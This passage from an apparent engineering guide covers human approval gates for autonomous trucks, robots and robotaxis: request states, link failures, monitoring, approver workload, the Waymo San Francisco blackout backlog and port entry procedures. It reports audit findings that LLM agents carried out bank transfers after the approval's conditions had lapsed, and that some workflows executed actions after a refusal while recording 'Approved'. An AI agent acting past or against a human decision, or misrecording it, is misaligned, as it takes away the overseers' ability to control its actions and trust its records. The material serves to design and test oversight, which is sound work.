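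Tests of these designs mostly involved office work. Bindschaedler and colleagues reconstructed records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance. This shows that the design is feasible, but not that it would outperform an existing approval system. Zhang and colleagues ran 206 business tasks, and their software stopped every incorrect change they tested. But on a database, the software can make a change privately, inspect the result and undo it before anyone relies on it. A truck can't test a crossing this way, so checks before an action starts matter more for machines.

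### The states of a request

Every request should be in exactly one state at any time, and everyone on the site should use the same names for them.

| State | Meaning | What the machine does | What can follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed | The automatic checks are running | Stays in its safe state | Held, approved under a standing authorisation, changed, refused |
| Held | The request is waiting for the approver | Stays in its safe state | Approved, changed, refused, expired |
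| Changed | A rule or the approver has altered the action | Stays in its safe state | Proposed |
| Approved | A valid approval exists | Starts if the final check passes | Executed, aborted, refused, expired |
| Refused | A person or a rule has turned the action down | Looks for another plan | Nothing |
| Expired | The request or its approval has run out of time | Stays in its safe state | Nothing |
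| Executed | The machine has finished, and a check has confirmed the effect | Continues its work | Nothing |
| Aborted | The machine started but did not finish | Goes to the safe state set for this action | Nothing |

The last four states are final. If the truck tries again, the gate opens a new request with a new number, so an old approval can never match it. The site should also stop the planner from repeating a request immediately after a refusal, unless something relevant has changed. Otherwise, after several requests, the approver may allow an action she first refused.

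A changed action goes back to "proposed" because even a cautious change can cause trouble. If the controller halves the truck's speed to 5 km/h, the crossing takes 43 seconds instead of 22, and another truck may be due in the lane by then. Bindschaedler and colleagues store the original action, the edit and the result, and allow only the result.

While the truck is moving, the request stays "approved" but needs another label to show progress. Qin and colleagues use "running", "paused", "escalated" and "recovering".

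### Timeouts and lost connections

If nobody answers in time, the request expires and the machine stays in its safe state, unless the site has deliberately set up a veto for that action.

If the link fails after the approval arrives but before the truck moves, the truck should stay where it is, even if the approval is still valid, because the controller can no longer cancel it. In practice the approval will expire within seconds, and the truck can request another when the link returns.

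A link that fails during the movement is harder to deal with. If the truck stops halfway through the detour, it will be in the opposite lane, where other vehicles may meet it. Finishing the detour takes another 11 seconds, with the laser scanners still on, and is probably safer. A robot arm above a workbench should probably stop, unless it is holding something that it could drop. The site has to decide this for each action type in advance and store the answer on the machine, because the machine can't request a decision without the link.

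The link may also fail just after the machine finishes, so the control room never receives confirmation. Zhang and colleagues discuss the same problem with a payment. Sending it again could pay the bill twice, so their software records the outcome as indeterminate and holds back all dependent work until someone finds out what happened. Similarly, if an emergency robot is told to turn a valve by 90 degrees, the reply gets lost and the software repeats the command, the valve may turn by 180. It is safer to command a position ("closed") than a movement ("turn by 90 degrees"), and to read the valve's position before sending anything again.

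The gate can also crash. When it does, the design by Qin and colleagues halts all actions, which they admit can itself cause failures when time is short. A simple rule for restarting is that every unused approval expires and the approver gets a list of unfinished requests. This means repeating some work, but nobody has to guess which approvals still apply.

### Watching the movement and confirming the effect

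Qin and colleagues tested how much it helps to keep checking after the start. They simulated a robot arm on a mobile base and compared six arrangements, from no gate to their full design, in 1,000 randomised trials each. In half of the trials the robot tried something that it had no permission to do. In the rest, something went wrong after a permitted action had begun, such as too much force or a person coming close. They also tested recovery from failures such as a missed grasp or a blocked path. Four of the six arrangements show the pattern:

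| Arrangement | Unauthorised actions intercepted | Unsafe continuation after a change | Successful recovery from a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No gate | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules before the start | 59.5% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Two-stage check before the start | 96.2% | 100% | 38.3% |
| Full design, with watching and recovery | 96.2% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

The two-stage check intercepted as many unauthorised actions as the full design, but the robot carried on every time conditions became unsafe after it had started. An approval covers only the conditions the approver saw, so even a careful check cannot account for a mechanic who walks into the lane ten seconds later.

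The exact figures mean less than they seem to because the researchers chose the probability that the monitoring software would notice a violation. They set it to 60% on average, and the software noticed 61.3% of violations. When they set it to 100%, unsafe continuation fell to zero. The experiment therefore shows that monitoring helps if it works, but not how well it would work on a real robot. The researchers also drew the simulated approvals at random, so the results provide no evidence about human judgement.

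The monitoring software detected only 24.8% of the cases in which a person came close, because it ignored people except in the setting designed for shared workspaces. Configuring a real machine this way is dangerous, since the person most at risk may be someone nobody expected to be there. Detection of people should stay on everywhere, as a safety function that does not depend on the gate. Undoing an action was also unreliable. It succeeded in 53.3% of attempts, partly because some actions have nothing to reverse, so an approver shouldn't assume that a mistake can be undone.

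In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that software agents also act on approvals whose conditions have lapsed. In one test, a user approved a bank transfer only if a certain reserve stayed in the account, and then another payment reduced the balance. With each of three AI models, the agent still made the transfer in all four test cases. In another test, the user withdrew an approval and gave a new one, but the old transfer went out before the software processed the user's message.

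Both faults have physical counterparts. If the yard controller allows the crossing because the crane driver has promised to stay put, the gate should monitor the crane's drive, since it cannot monitor the promise, and cancel the approval if the drive comes on. The cancellation also needs a fast route to the truck, ahead of any queued commands, because otherwise it may arrive after the truck has left.

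The last step is to find out whether the action worked. Kenghagho K., Weibel and colleagues (2025), in *RobAuditor*, built software that can check whether a robot's action is feasible before it starts and whether it succeeded afterwards. It uses touch sensors, joint positions, cameras and a simulated copy of the workspace. Each check returns a yes or no, a confidence level, an explanation and, after a failure, a recovery plan. They demonstrated it on laboratory robots that test medical products for sterility. When somebody unexpectedly moved a canister and the robot failed to grasp it, the software reported the failure and produced a recovery plan, which the robot carried out. This was a proof of concept, so it does not show how often the checks are wrong.

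RobAuditor combines such checks by multiplying the confidence of each part of an action, and reports success only if the product is above 0.5. If an action has seven parts, each with 90% confidence of success, the product is 0.48 and RobAuditor reports a failure. In a port, that could mean a false alarm at the end of every long job. It may be better to choose one or two important results, such as "truck 27 is back in its own lane", and confirm them with a sensor that the planner does not use, such as a camera on the crane.

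### When the action does not follow the decision

In November 2026, Deng and colleagues checked whether software does what the approver decided. They audited AI agents that handle retail orders, bank transfers and office workflows. None of these agents controlled a machine, but the audit covers the same chain from a decision to an effect.

Each of three models handled 100 retail cases twice from the same starting point, once with an approval and once with a refusal. Outcomes were judged by changes in the shop's records, not by what the agent said it had done. No agent carried out a refused action in the 300 refusal runs. In seven of the 300 approval runs, the agent left approved work unfinished. One agent received approval to cancel two orders, cancelled the first, and asked again about the second. Not all seven were plain mistakes, since in one case the agent had found a price difference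 and asked the user to confirm it.

The software around the models lost more approvals than the models did. With one widely used toolkit, when a user approved two cancellations in a single reply, only one went through. This happened in all three tasks and with all three models, though separate replies worked. In another toolkit, half of the 672 approved actions never happened because the software had paused and resumed. It still had the approval on file but had dropped the action from its to-do list. Repairing the list allowed all 672 to go through.

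A machine's failure to carry out an approved action can be as bad for its operator as carrying out a forbidden one. Suppose an incident commander approves closing two gas valves, the robot closes one, and the screen shows "approved" beside both. A crew might go in believing both valves are closed. The screen should therefore show the state of each action separately, and the system should raise an alarm if an approved action has neither finished nor failed within its expected time.

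In another part of the audit, Deng and colleagues examined 100 publicly shared workflows built by users of the automation tool n8n, and could compare approval with refusal in 59 of them. Four carried out the protected action after a refusal. Three requested a decision but did not check the response, and the fourth followed its refusal branch but wrote "Approved" into the record. All four would have passed an inspection that checked only whether an approval step existed. The sample was small and deliberately chosen, so it can't reliably show how common such faults are, but these failures show why a site should test its gate by refusing actions and checking whether the machine stays still.

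### Automatic checks beside the human one

*RoboSafe* (2025) describes an automatic check that could run before the approver's review. Before each step, a second AI model looks at the scene and writes short conditions that ordinary software can test, such as whether there is a fork in the microwave the robot is about to switch on. It also tracks earlier steps, so a robot that turns on a stove must turn it off within a set number of steps.

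The researchers tested *RoboSafe* with three planning methods in a simulated household. Without protection, the robots carried out 84% of the hazardous tasks and 96% of the harmless ones. With *RoboSafe*, they carried out 4.8% of the hazardous tasks and 89% of the harmless ones. ThinkSafe, a rival method, reduced the hazardous tasks carried out to 7.6%, but it blocked so much that the robots completed only 24% of the harmless ones. Reporting only the results for hazardous tasks would make the two methods look almost equally good.

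Hazards that build up over several steps were much harder. For long tasks with rules about timing and order, the robots produced a safe plan 37% of the time, up from 10%. The planners ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so newer models may do better. The researchers also tried the check on a small real robot arm, asking it to swing a knife about and to drop a wooden block on a person lying below. In both cases, the arm picked up the object and then stopped. They report no success rate for the arm, so this test shows little beyond the fact that the check can run on real hardware.

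An automatic check like this is good at removing obviously dangerous requests before an approver has to review them. Its effect on the remaining risk is harder to judge. If the check lets through 4.8% of hazardous actions and an approver catches 70% of those (an invented figure), then 1.4% get past both. But this assumes that the check and the approver make unrelated mistakes. If a pallet hides a worker from the only camera, both will probably miss the worker. An approver may also look less carefully after learning that software has passed the request. The automatic check therefore works best when it covers what software can measure and the approver judges the rest.

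### Where to put the gate

The simplest option is to put the gate **in the model**, by telling the planner in its instructions which actions need approval. One method tested in *RoboSafe* added safety rules to the planner's instructions, and the robots still carried out about 75% of the hazardous tasks. A planner that misreads the scene will also misjudge whether its action needs approval. Such instructions are still worth having because they save the approver time, but a site shouldn't rely on them to block any action.

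Most of the gate belongs in software separate from the planner. The site can then change a rule without retraining or replacing the planner, and an auditor can read the rules. Qin and colleagues reviewed 240,000 logged decisions from their simulations and found that, with their design, no action had reached the robot without passing both the permission check and the rule check. That result depends on the motors accepting commands only from the gate, which is easy to arrange in a simulation. On a real truck, the maintenance laptop, the remote-driving console and the maker's update service may also be able to send commands, so the builder has to list every route to the motors and either close it or run it through the gate.

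The software that handles requests and approvers can run in the control room, but the final check has to run on the machine, because the machine has the current sensor data and its link to the control room may fail.

**Safety-rated hardware**, meaning controllers, relays and scanners built to the performance levels described earlier, should handle anything that must work within milliseconds or keep working if the gate fails. Qin and colleagues exclude reflexive collision avoidance and very fast motor control from their design for this reason. Their checks took less than a microsecond in simulation, but passing messages between programs on a real robot typically adds 100 to 500 microseconds per call. That delay makes no difference to a truck waiting beside a crane, but it is too long for some motor-control loops.

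This hardware can test only simple facts, such as whether the truck is under 10 km/h, inside its zone and clear of obstacles. It cannot check whether the path is the one the controller saw. A sensible division is for the software to decide which movement may start and for the hardware to enforce limits that no approval can raise. The hardware can also keep the brakes on unless it receives a steady signal from the gate software on the truck. If that software crashes, the signal stops and the brakes stop the truck, even if no other software detects the fault.

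A factory with one robot behind a fence may need none of this software. If the only gated action is restarting the cell after someone has been inside, a key switch beside the door, wired into the safety controller, does the same job and is much easier to check.

### When two approvers are worth it

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave approval by more than one person out of their design, so the case for a second approver has to rest mainly on reasoning. As an invented example, suppose each approver catches 70% of unsafe requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, they catch 91% together. But if the second approver sees that the first has approved the request, and catches only 20% of what the first missed, they catch 76% together.

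In the cost test from the crane example, one request in 500 was unsafe and handling a request cost 7 euros. If a second approver costs another 7 euros per request and their mistakes are unrelated to the first approver's, they are worth the cost when the possible loss is above about 17,000 euros. If they mostly repeat the first approver's judgement, the possible loss has to be above about 58,000 euros.

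Two approvers therefore make sense when an action could do serious, irreversible harm, the machine can wait for both, and each knows something the other does not. In a decision to close a gas valve during a fire, for example, the incident commander knows what the crews need, and the gas company knows who would lose their supply. Two controllers looking at the same screen in the same room add much less, although requiring both still stops one person from approving an action alone.

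The gate should show each approver the request without the other's answer and, where possible, a different question. A refusal by either should be final. Both approvals must apply to the same version of the action, so if the second approver lowers the speed or moves the path, the first approval lapses and that person has to review the new version. The time limit on the action should run from the earlier approval, because it is based on older evidence.

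## Giving approvers enough information and time

An approval gate can work as designed and still release a dangerous movement if the approver can't tell from the screen what the machine is about to do, or has more requests waiting than anyone could examine properly. Adding staff helps until many machines need an answer at once for the same reason, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco in December 2025.

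### What a request should show

Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, divides awareness of a situation into three levels: noticing what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. An approver has to do all three in under a minute, for a place where she isn't standing. For the truck waiting to pass crane 7, the screen might show this (an invented example):

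| What the approver needs | What the screen shows |
| --- | --- |
| The action | Truck 27 will pass crane 7 in the opposite lane, 60 m at up to 10 km/h, for about 22 seconds |
| The reason | Crane 7 has stood across the truck's lane for six minutes |
| A live view | The truck's cameras and one on a lamp post, each marked with the age of its picture |
| What the truck is unsure of | A shaded area behind the crane's left leg, which the scanner cannot see |
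| The result of refusing | The truck stays put, and the ship's crane runs out of work in about four minutes |
| The time left | 49 seconds. If nobody answers, the truck stays put |

The shaded area is more useful than a figure like "94% confident" because it shows the approver where to look. The result of refusing is easy to leave out, but without it she has to guess how serious the consequences will be, and under pressure she may overestimate them.

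The wording of the question matters too. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary details of the school bus incident mentioned earlier. In Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past. Four other vehicles had already passed the bus, which may have made the scene look normal.

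The NTSB has not determined the cause, but the question had a weakness whatever the agent was thinking. It was about a fact and did not name the action that would follow, and "No", which sounds cautious, let the car proceed. If the question had been "Pass this stopped bus?", the same answer would have kept the car stopped. A site should word all its requests so that "no" means "don't move".

The camera views an approver needs depend on where hazards come from. A truck about to reverse, for example, needs different views from one about to overtake. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 people watched for hazards around a simulated ground vehicle and a simulated drone, with four views for each. The ground vehicle had three views to the front and one to the rear. The drone had one each to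 the front, rear, top and bottom, because other drones flew around it at three different heights.

Real systems provide some of the items on this list. Zoox's remote staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and see its planned actions, according to the company's letter to Markey (2026). That gives them the action and the live view, but not the independent evidence that the lamp-post camera provides.

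### How approvers go wrong

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, including watching for the automation's rare failures. Experiments have found several reasons why people are bad at this kind of monitoring.

One risk is automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

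Approvers who know the work may be less prone to automation bias than people who don't. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, on tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field, and three other studies that tested experts this way found much weaker evidence of bias. The studies differed in other ways, and none concerned moving machinery, but the pattern is a reason to recruit approvers who have worked in the yard.

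Attention also fades over time. In a 1940s experiment, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and report whenever it took a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and 26% in the second. Bainbridge cited this work when she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. This affects supervisors most, but an approver who gets two requests an hour has the same problem when one arrives.

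People who supervise too many machines lose track of what each one is doing. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight while handling other tasks. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles. The results also suggested that performance drops once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time. A terminal can use that figure as a staffing limit, but should check it against its own results because it comes from a military task.

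Finally, approving can become a habit. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, 2005) had people look for tools in pictures of jumbled objects, much as airport staff search luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. In the earlier invented examples, only one request in 500 was unsafe, so an approver would have even more practice at finding nothing wrong.

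The effort of refusing also affects what people approve. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. An approval screen creates the same incentive if "allow" takes one click and "refuse" opens a form.

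A site can test for these problems before it relies on a new screen. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) compared usability, mental load and performance under three conditions as eight pairs of operators carried out simulated disaster tasks, such as detecting radiation. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) studied 27 people supervising a simulated robot as it explored tunnels. After each of four runs, they rated their own interventions as timely, early or late and explained why they had stepped in. A port could run similar tests with replays of old requests. It should test its own yard controllers rather than rely on these results, because most people in the two studies were students or research staff.

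### How many approvers a site needs

Suppose a terminal has 40 trucks, each truck makes 3 requests an hour, and an approver takes 45 seconds to decide each request (these figures are invented). That makes 120 requests and 5,400 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep 1.5 approvers busy full time. Two approvers look like enough, since each would be free a quarter of the time.

But requests arrive at random, and sometimes several come together. The Erlang C formula, which telephone engineers developed for call queues, estimates the effect. For a load a and c approvers, the chance that a new request has to wait is

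P = X ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + X), where X = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

and the mean wait is P × decision time ÷ (c − a). With two approvers, X is 4.5 and P is 4.5 ÷ 7, or 0.64. The mean wait is therefore 0.64 × 45 ÷ 0.5, or about 58 seconds.

| Approvers | Share of time each is busy | Requests that wait | Mean wait | Requests that wait over 45 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 75% | 64% | 58 s | 39% |
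| 3 | 50% | 24% | 7 s | 5% |
| 4 | 38% | 7% | 1 s | 0.6% |

The last column matters most for safety. If a request expires after 90 seconds and the decision takes 45, the approver has too little time for any request that has waited more than 45 seconds. With two approvers this happens 47 times an hour, and each time the approver must hurry or let the request expire. The formula assumes that requests never expire, so the real figures would differ somewhat. Two approvers are also above the 70% limit.

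A third approver costs 60 euros an hour and saves about 51 seconds per request, which adds up to 1.7 hours of truck waiting time every hour. If each waiting truck also holds up a crane, at the earlier combined rate of 320 euros an hour, this saves about 540 euros an hour. The terminal should probably stop at three approvers, because a fourth would save about 61 euros an hour and cost 60.

Other companies' staffing ratios are a poor guide to how many approvers this terminal needs. At Waymo's ratio of about 70 agents to 3,000 cars, it would have less than one. But Waymo's agents usually answer within seconds, and according to the company's letter to Senator Edward J. Markey, the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent replies. Outsiders can't tell how busy the agents are, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often remote staff help their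 vehicles.

A limit on machines per person should therefore start from the number of requests. An approver who spends 45 seconds on each request and is busy 70% of the time can handle 56 requests an hour, or the requests from about 18 of these trucks. If a software update halves the number of requests, the limit doubles, but a new type of cargo that triggers more requests would lower it.

### When the requests come together

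Now suppose heavy rain interferes with the scanners and every moving truck makes 9 requests an hour. Three approvers can clear 240 an hour, but 360 arrive, so the queue at first grows by 120 an hour. Waiting trucks make no new requests, so the queue levels off when about 13 of the 40 trucks are standing still and the other 27 make roughly the 240 requests an hour that the approvers can handle. Each request then waits about two and a half minutes, so with a 90-second limit most would expire before anyone looked at them.

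If something stops all 40 trucks at once, the last one waits ten minutes for an answer. Answering them all within 90 seconds would take 20 approvers, and no terminal will pay for that many in case this happens. The Erlang formula doesn't account for this situation because it assumes that requests arrive independently.

Waymo had this problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

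Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that some traffic signals were dark from noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests from the cars rose far above normal, and cars waited at junctions for answers. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of being unable to proceed without help. In over 96% of these stops, the car later drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as traffic congestion.

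*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's emergency services, describes how the waiting affected other people. 911 dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's line for first responders, spending two hours and 36 minutes on them in total, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, so ending new trips did not quickly clear the cars already on the streets.

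According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo told a hearing that the surge in requests had delayed answers on its emergency line as well as approvals. A site needs different people to answer emergency calls and handle approvals. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that from July 2026, California law requires operators of driverless cars to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

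Having fewer cars per agent might not have prevented the backlog. Even with all 829 cars out at once, 70 agents working only on San Francisco would have had about 12 cars each, far fewer than the company's usual 43. The figure of 70 agents dates from two months later. Some agents work in the Philippines, which one of the city's supervisors objected to at the hearing. Their link has a median one-way delay of 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 from the United States, but the extra tenth of a second makes no difference to a car that waits several minutes for an agent to become free.

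Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles, called the event a failure of operational management, not of software. That seems right. It was sensible for each car to stop when its software could not determine what to do, but Waymo had no plan for this happening to hundreds of cars at once.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals, and can now mark a whole region as blacked out. Its product director told the hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). In effect, someone at Waymo can switch on a standing authorisation for one area. This should prevent the same backlog, but it removes the human check during an emergency. The 7,000 crossings are only moderate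 evidence that the cars can cross safely without that check, because agents confirmed some of them. Even if all 7,000 had been unaided and safe, the true rate of unsafe crossings could still be as high as one in 2,300 by the 3/n rule.

The change also deals with only one cause. Campbell (2026) reported on 18 November in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo had paused its service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Waymo had monitored the storm and cut the number of cars on the road beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026). Koopman told Insurance Journal that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

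### Planning for a surge

A site can prepare for a surge without knowing what will cause it. It first needs an alarm based on the number of requests. The terminal with 40 trucks expects 20 requests in ten minutes, so it might set the alarm at 35. Random variation alone would set off the alarm about once every five days, while a tripling of requests would almost always set it off within ten minutes.

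The next step is to reduce the number of machines that can request approval. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are, and if necessary it makes fewer robotaxis available, calls in more staff or moves requests to another centre. At the terminal, parking 20 of the 40 trucks would cut requests from 360 an hour to 180, which three approvers can handle. This would halve the terminal's transport capacity, so the shift manager needs clear authority to order it without first negotiating with the ship's agent.

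If all the requests have the same cause, one decision may cover them. A manager could check the cause once and issue a standing authorisation for the affected area, with a speed limit and an expiry time. The site should write and test this authorisation in advance, because someone drafting safety rules with 30 trucks waiting will probably forget a condition.

The order in which approvers answer requests also matters. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some of the stopped robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, and that clearing a jam may require releasing particular cars first. This is hard if the software treats each vehicle separately. An approver who takes requests in order of arrival could approve ten trucks that cannot move because the eleventh is in their way. The queue should therefore start with any truck that is blocking a fire road or other trucks.

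Waiting is still the right default when nobody answers, provided the machine waits in a suitable place. A car that stops in the middle of a junction is in little danger itself, but it may block an ambulance. The terminal can mark waiting places and have its trucks request approval there, before they enter a junction or a narrow lane. This takes some space and some time, since trucks will stop further from the obstacle. The terminal also needs people who can go out and move a truck by hand. KQED reports that Waymo knew of 62 such retrievals by its own roadside staff or tow trucks during the power cut.

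### Keeping approvers alert

Rotation is the simplest remedy for fading attention, but companies disagree about how much of it people need. May Mobility gives its remote staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus half an hour for lunch. On that schedule, a person is at the desk for six hours and 55 minutes of an eight-and-a-quarter-hour shift, so keeping three desks occupied takes about 3.6 people. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts and must leave their desks for lunch and other breaks. Each change of approver also loses information. If the crane driver has just promised to stay put, the new approver has to know that, so it is better to change over between requests and to write such promises on the screen.

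Planted test requests, which look real but cannot release a machine, help counter the habit of approving everything. If three approvers share 120 requests an hour, each sees 40. If one request in 500 is unsafe, each approver will see an unsafe one about every 12.5 hours, so many shifts will contain none. If the site makes one request in 50 an unsafe test, each approver sees a test about every 75 minutes, for 2% more work. The answers also show how many unsafe requests the approvers catch. An approver may mistake a real emergency for a test, so the procedure after a refusal should be the same for both. The software should stop sending tests as soon as a surge begins.

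Asking for a written reason slows approvers down, which is partly the purpose, but it can also make requests wait much longer. If it adds ten seconds to every decision, the work that would keep 1.5 approvers fully busy becomes enough for 1.8. The mean wait then rises from 7 seconds to 17 with three approvers, and from 58 seconds to nearly five minutes with two. A site should therefore ask for reasons only where the action could seriously hurt someone. Approvers soon click through a drop-down list out of habit, so it is better to ask for a fact they can get only by checking, such as the name of the crane driver they spoke to. Asking for a reason only when someone refuses makes approval the easier choice.

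### Real and apparent control

Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, which draws on a book chapter about remote and autonomous operations, argues that a final approval button gives only an appearance of control when the people pressing it know too little about the situation or have no real chance to change the outcome. Stig Ole Johnsen, one of the chapter's contributors, adds that people have to step in just when they are least engaged.

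The same researchers recommend making control part of the design from the start. The operator needs authority, competence, awareness of the situation and enough time, and the display should support all four. At the terminal, the controller must be able to refuse an action without a manager's permission and without losing a bonus for moving containers. Allowing enough time requires three approvers instead of two. These conditions are demanding, but a company can meet them for a few well-chosen actions.

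It is hard to tell whether approvers have enough information and time, because people may feel in control when they are not, or the reverse. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) proposes comparing how people feel with how they behave, and tested this on 24 people in a driving simulator using survey answers and driving data. A site could ask its approvers whether they feel able to refuse, then check how they behave. A high approval rate is weak evidence that approvers are not checking requests, because if one request in 500 is unsafe, a perfect approver would still approve 99.8% of them. Answers that take four seconds, when reading the screen properly takes 30, are much stronger evidence.

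If an action cannot wait for a proper review, or the site will not pay for enough approvers, the site should remove the approval button and either forbid the action or cover it with a standing authorisation.

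## Approving work in a container port

Machines in a container port can weigh over 100 tonnes when loaded, and they work close to people on foot. At most automated terminals, a person must give approval in at least three situations: when someone has to enter the area where the machines work, when a truck has stopped for an object it can't identify, and when a crane is about to make an unusual lift.

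### The terminal as a workplace

Quay cranes lift containers between the ship and the quay. Trucks or straddle carriers (tall machines that carry a container between their legs) take the containers to the yard, where straddle carriers or stacking cranes pile them up. Lorry drivers from haulage firms collect them there. Lashers work on the ship, fastening or releasing containers, sometimes a few metres from the crane's load. Maintenance crews go wherever equipment has broken down.

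Software called a terminal operating system decides which container goes where and issues jobs such as "take this container to block C". A job includes no path and no evidence that the way is clear, so nobody should treat it as an approval. The approval gate applies later, when the truck's planner has turned the job into a specific movement.

After two deaths at Auckland's port, the city council asked CHASNZ, a construction safety trust, to review the port's health and safety. The *Ports of Auckland Independent Health and Safety Review* lists potentially fatal risks in a port, including lifting, stacking, lashing at height, maintenance, and people walking among vehicles. Automating the trucks removes their drivers from the yard, but the lashers and maintenance crews remain.

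### Fenced yards and mixed traffic

According to a union statement in Scoop's *Common sense and international solidarity prevail*, Auckland's automated straddle carriers weighed over 100 tonnes when loaded and travelled at over 22 km/h. If a carrier at 22 km/h takes half a second to react and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared (both invented figures), it needs about 15 metres to stop. Even with a scanner, it could not stop in time for someone who stepped out from behind a stack five metres ahead. The operator has to keep people out or slow the carrier to about 11 km/h so that it can stop within that distance.

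Auckland used a geofence, a boundary set in software, to keep people out. At Felixstowe, by contrast, driverless trucks have worked alongside hauliers and manually driven vehicles since June 2023, according to Cracknell (2026) in *UK ports must move beyond automation trials to seize a global opportunity*. The fleet of 100 mentioned earlier includes a third batch that the port ordered in July 2026. Cracknell, who works for the government-backed body Zenzic, adds that over 95% of British ports are older sites with little spare space, and expects most of them to automate gradually among existing traffic.

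| | Fenced yard | Mixed traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People near the machines | Only those a controller has let in | Lorry drivers, other drivers and anyone who leaves a cab |
| What limits speed | The load and the road surface | How quickly the truck can stop for a person |
| Commonest approval | Entry and restart | Clearing a stopped truck |
| Main danger | Someone is inside without the controller's knowledge | Someone does what the truck did not predict |

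A fence also takes space from the rest of the port. *Lessons in Failure* (Haworth and Smith, 2023), a report commissioned by the International Transport Workers' Federation, describes how Auckland split its terminal. The automated third handled about 50,000 containers in nine months, or 8% of the port's total. The manual yard was usually near or above full capacity, and managers pressed its workers to go faster. An operator planning a fence should therefore work out what happens to the manual side when the automated side stops.

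### Letting a person in and restarting afterwards

In this invented example, a refrigerated container in block C sends a temperature alarm, and a technician needs 15 minutes beside it. The yard controller approves the entry:

1. The technician tells the controller which block, what job and how long.
2. The controller closes the block and a strip around it. The machines inside leave, and the fleet software sends no others.
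3. The controller checks on fixed cameras that the block is clear, because the software's own map may be wrong.
4. The controller releases the gate. Opening it makes safety-rated hardware hold the brakes on every machine that could reach the block.
5. The technician takes a personal key from a panel at the gate. While any key is missing, the hardware keeps the brakes on.

The strip has to be wider than a machine's stopping distance plus the possible error in its position, so it would be at least 16 metres for the carrier above. The key only prevents vehicles from moving, so anyone working on a machine also has to lock out its power.

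Restarting the machines takes two people, a technician and a controller, because each knows something the other doesn't. The technician returns the key to confirm that the job is finished and the tools are out. The controller checks that every key is back, looks at the cameras again, sounds a warning and lets the machines start at walking pace. If a key is missing, someone has to look for its holder. A spare key in the control room would allow a restart without that search.

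An approval procedure fails if people can skip it. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, examined the death of a crew member who was working near a ship's gantry crane. He had not made sure that the crane driver knew he was there or that the crane's power was off, although the ship's procedures required both. The crane's motion warnings were also not fully working. A gate or key that physically stops the crane would have been much harder to bypass than another required signature, which he could have skipped too.

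The investigators also found that the emergency operator lacked maps for directing responders to a specific location in the port. The entry record should therefore use block names that also appear on the ambulance service's maps.

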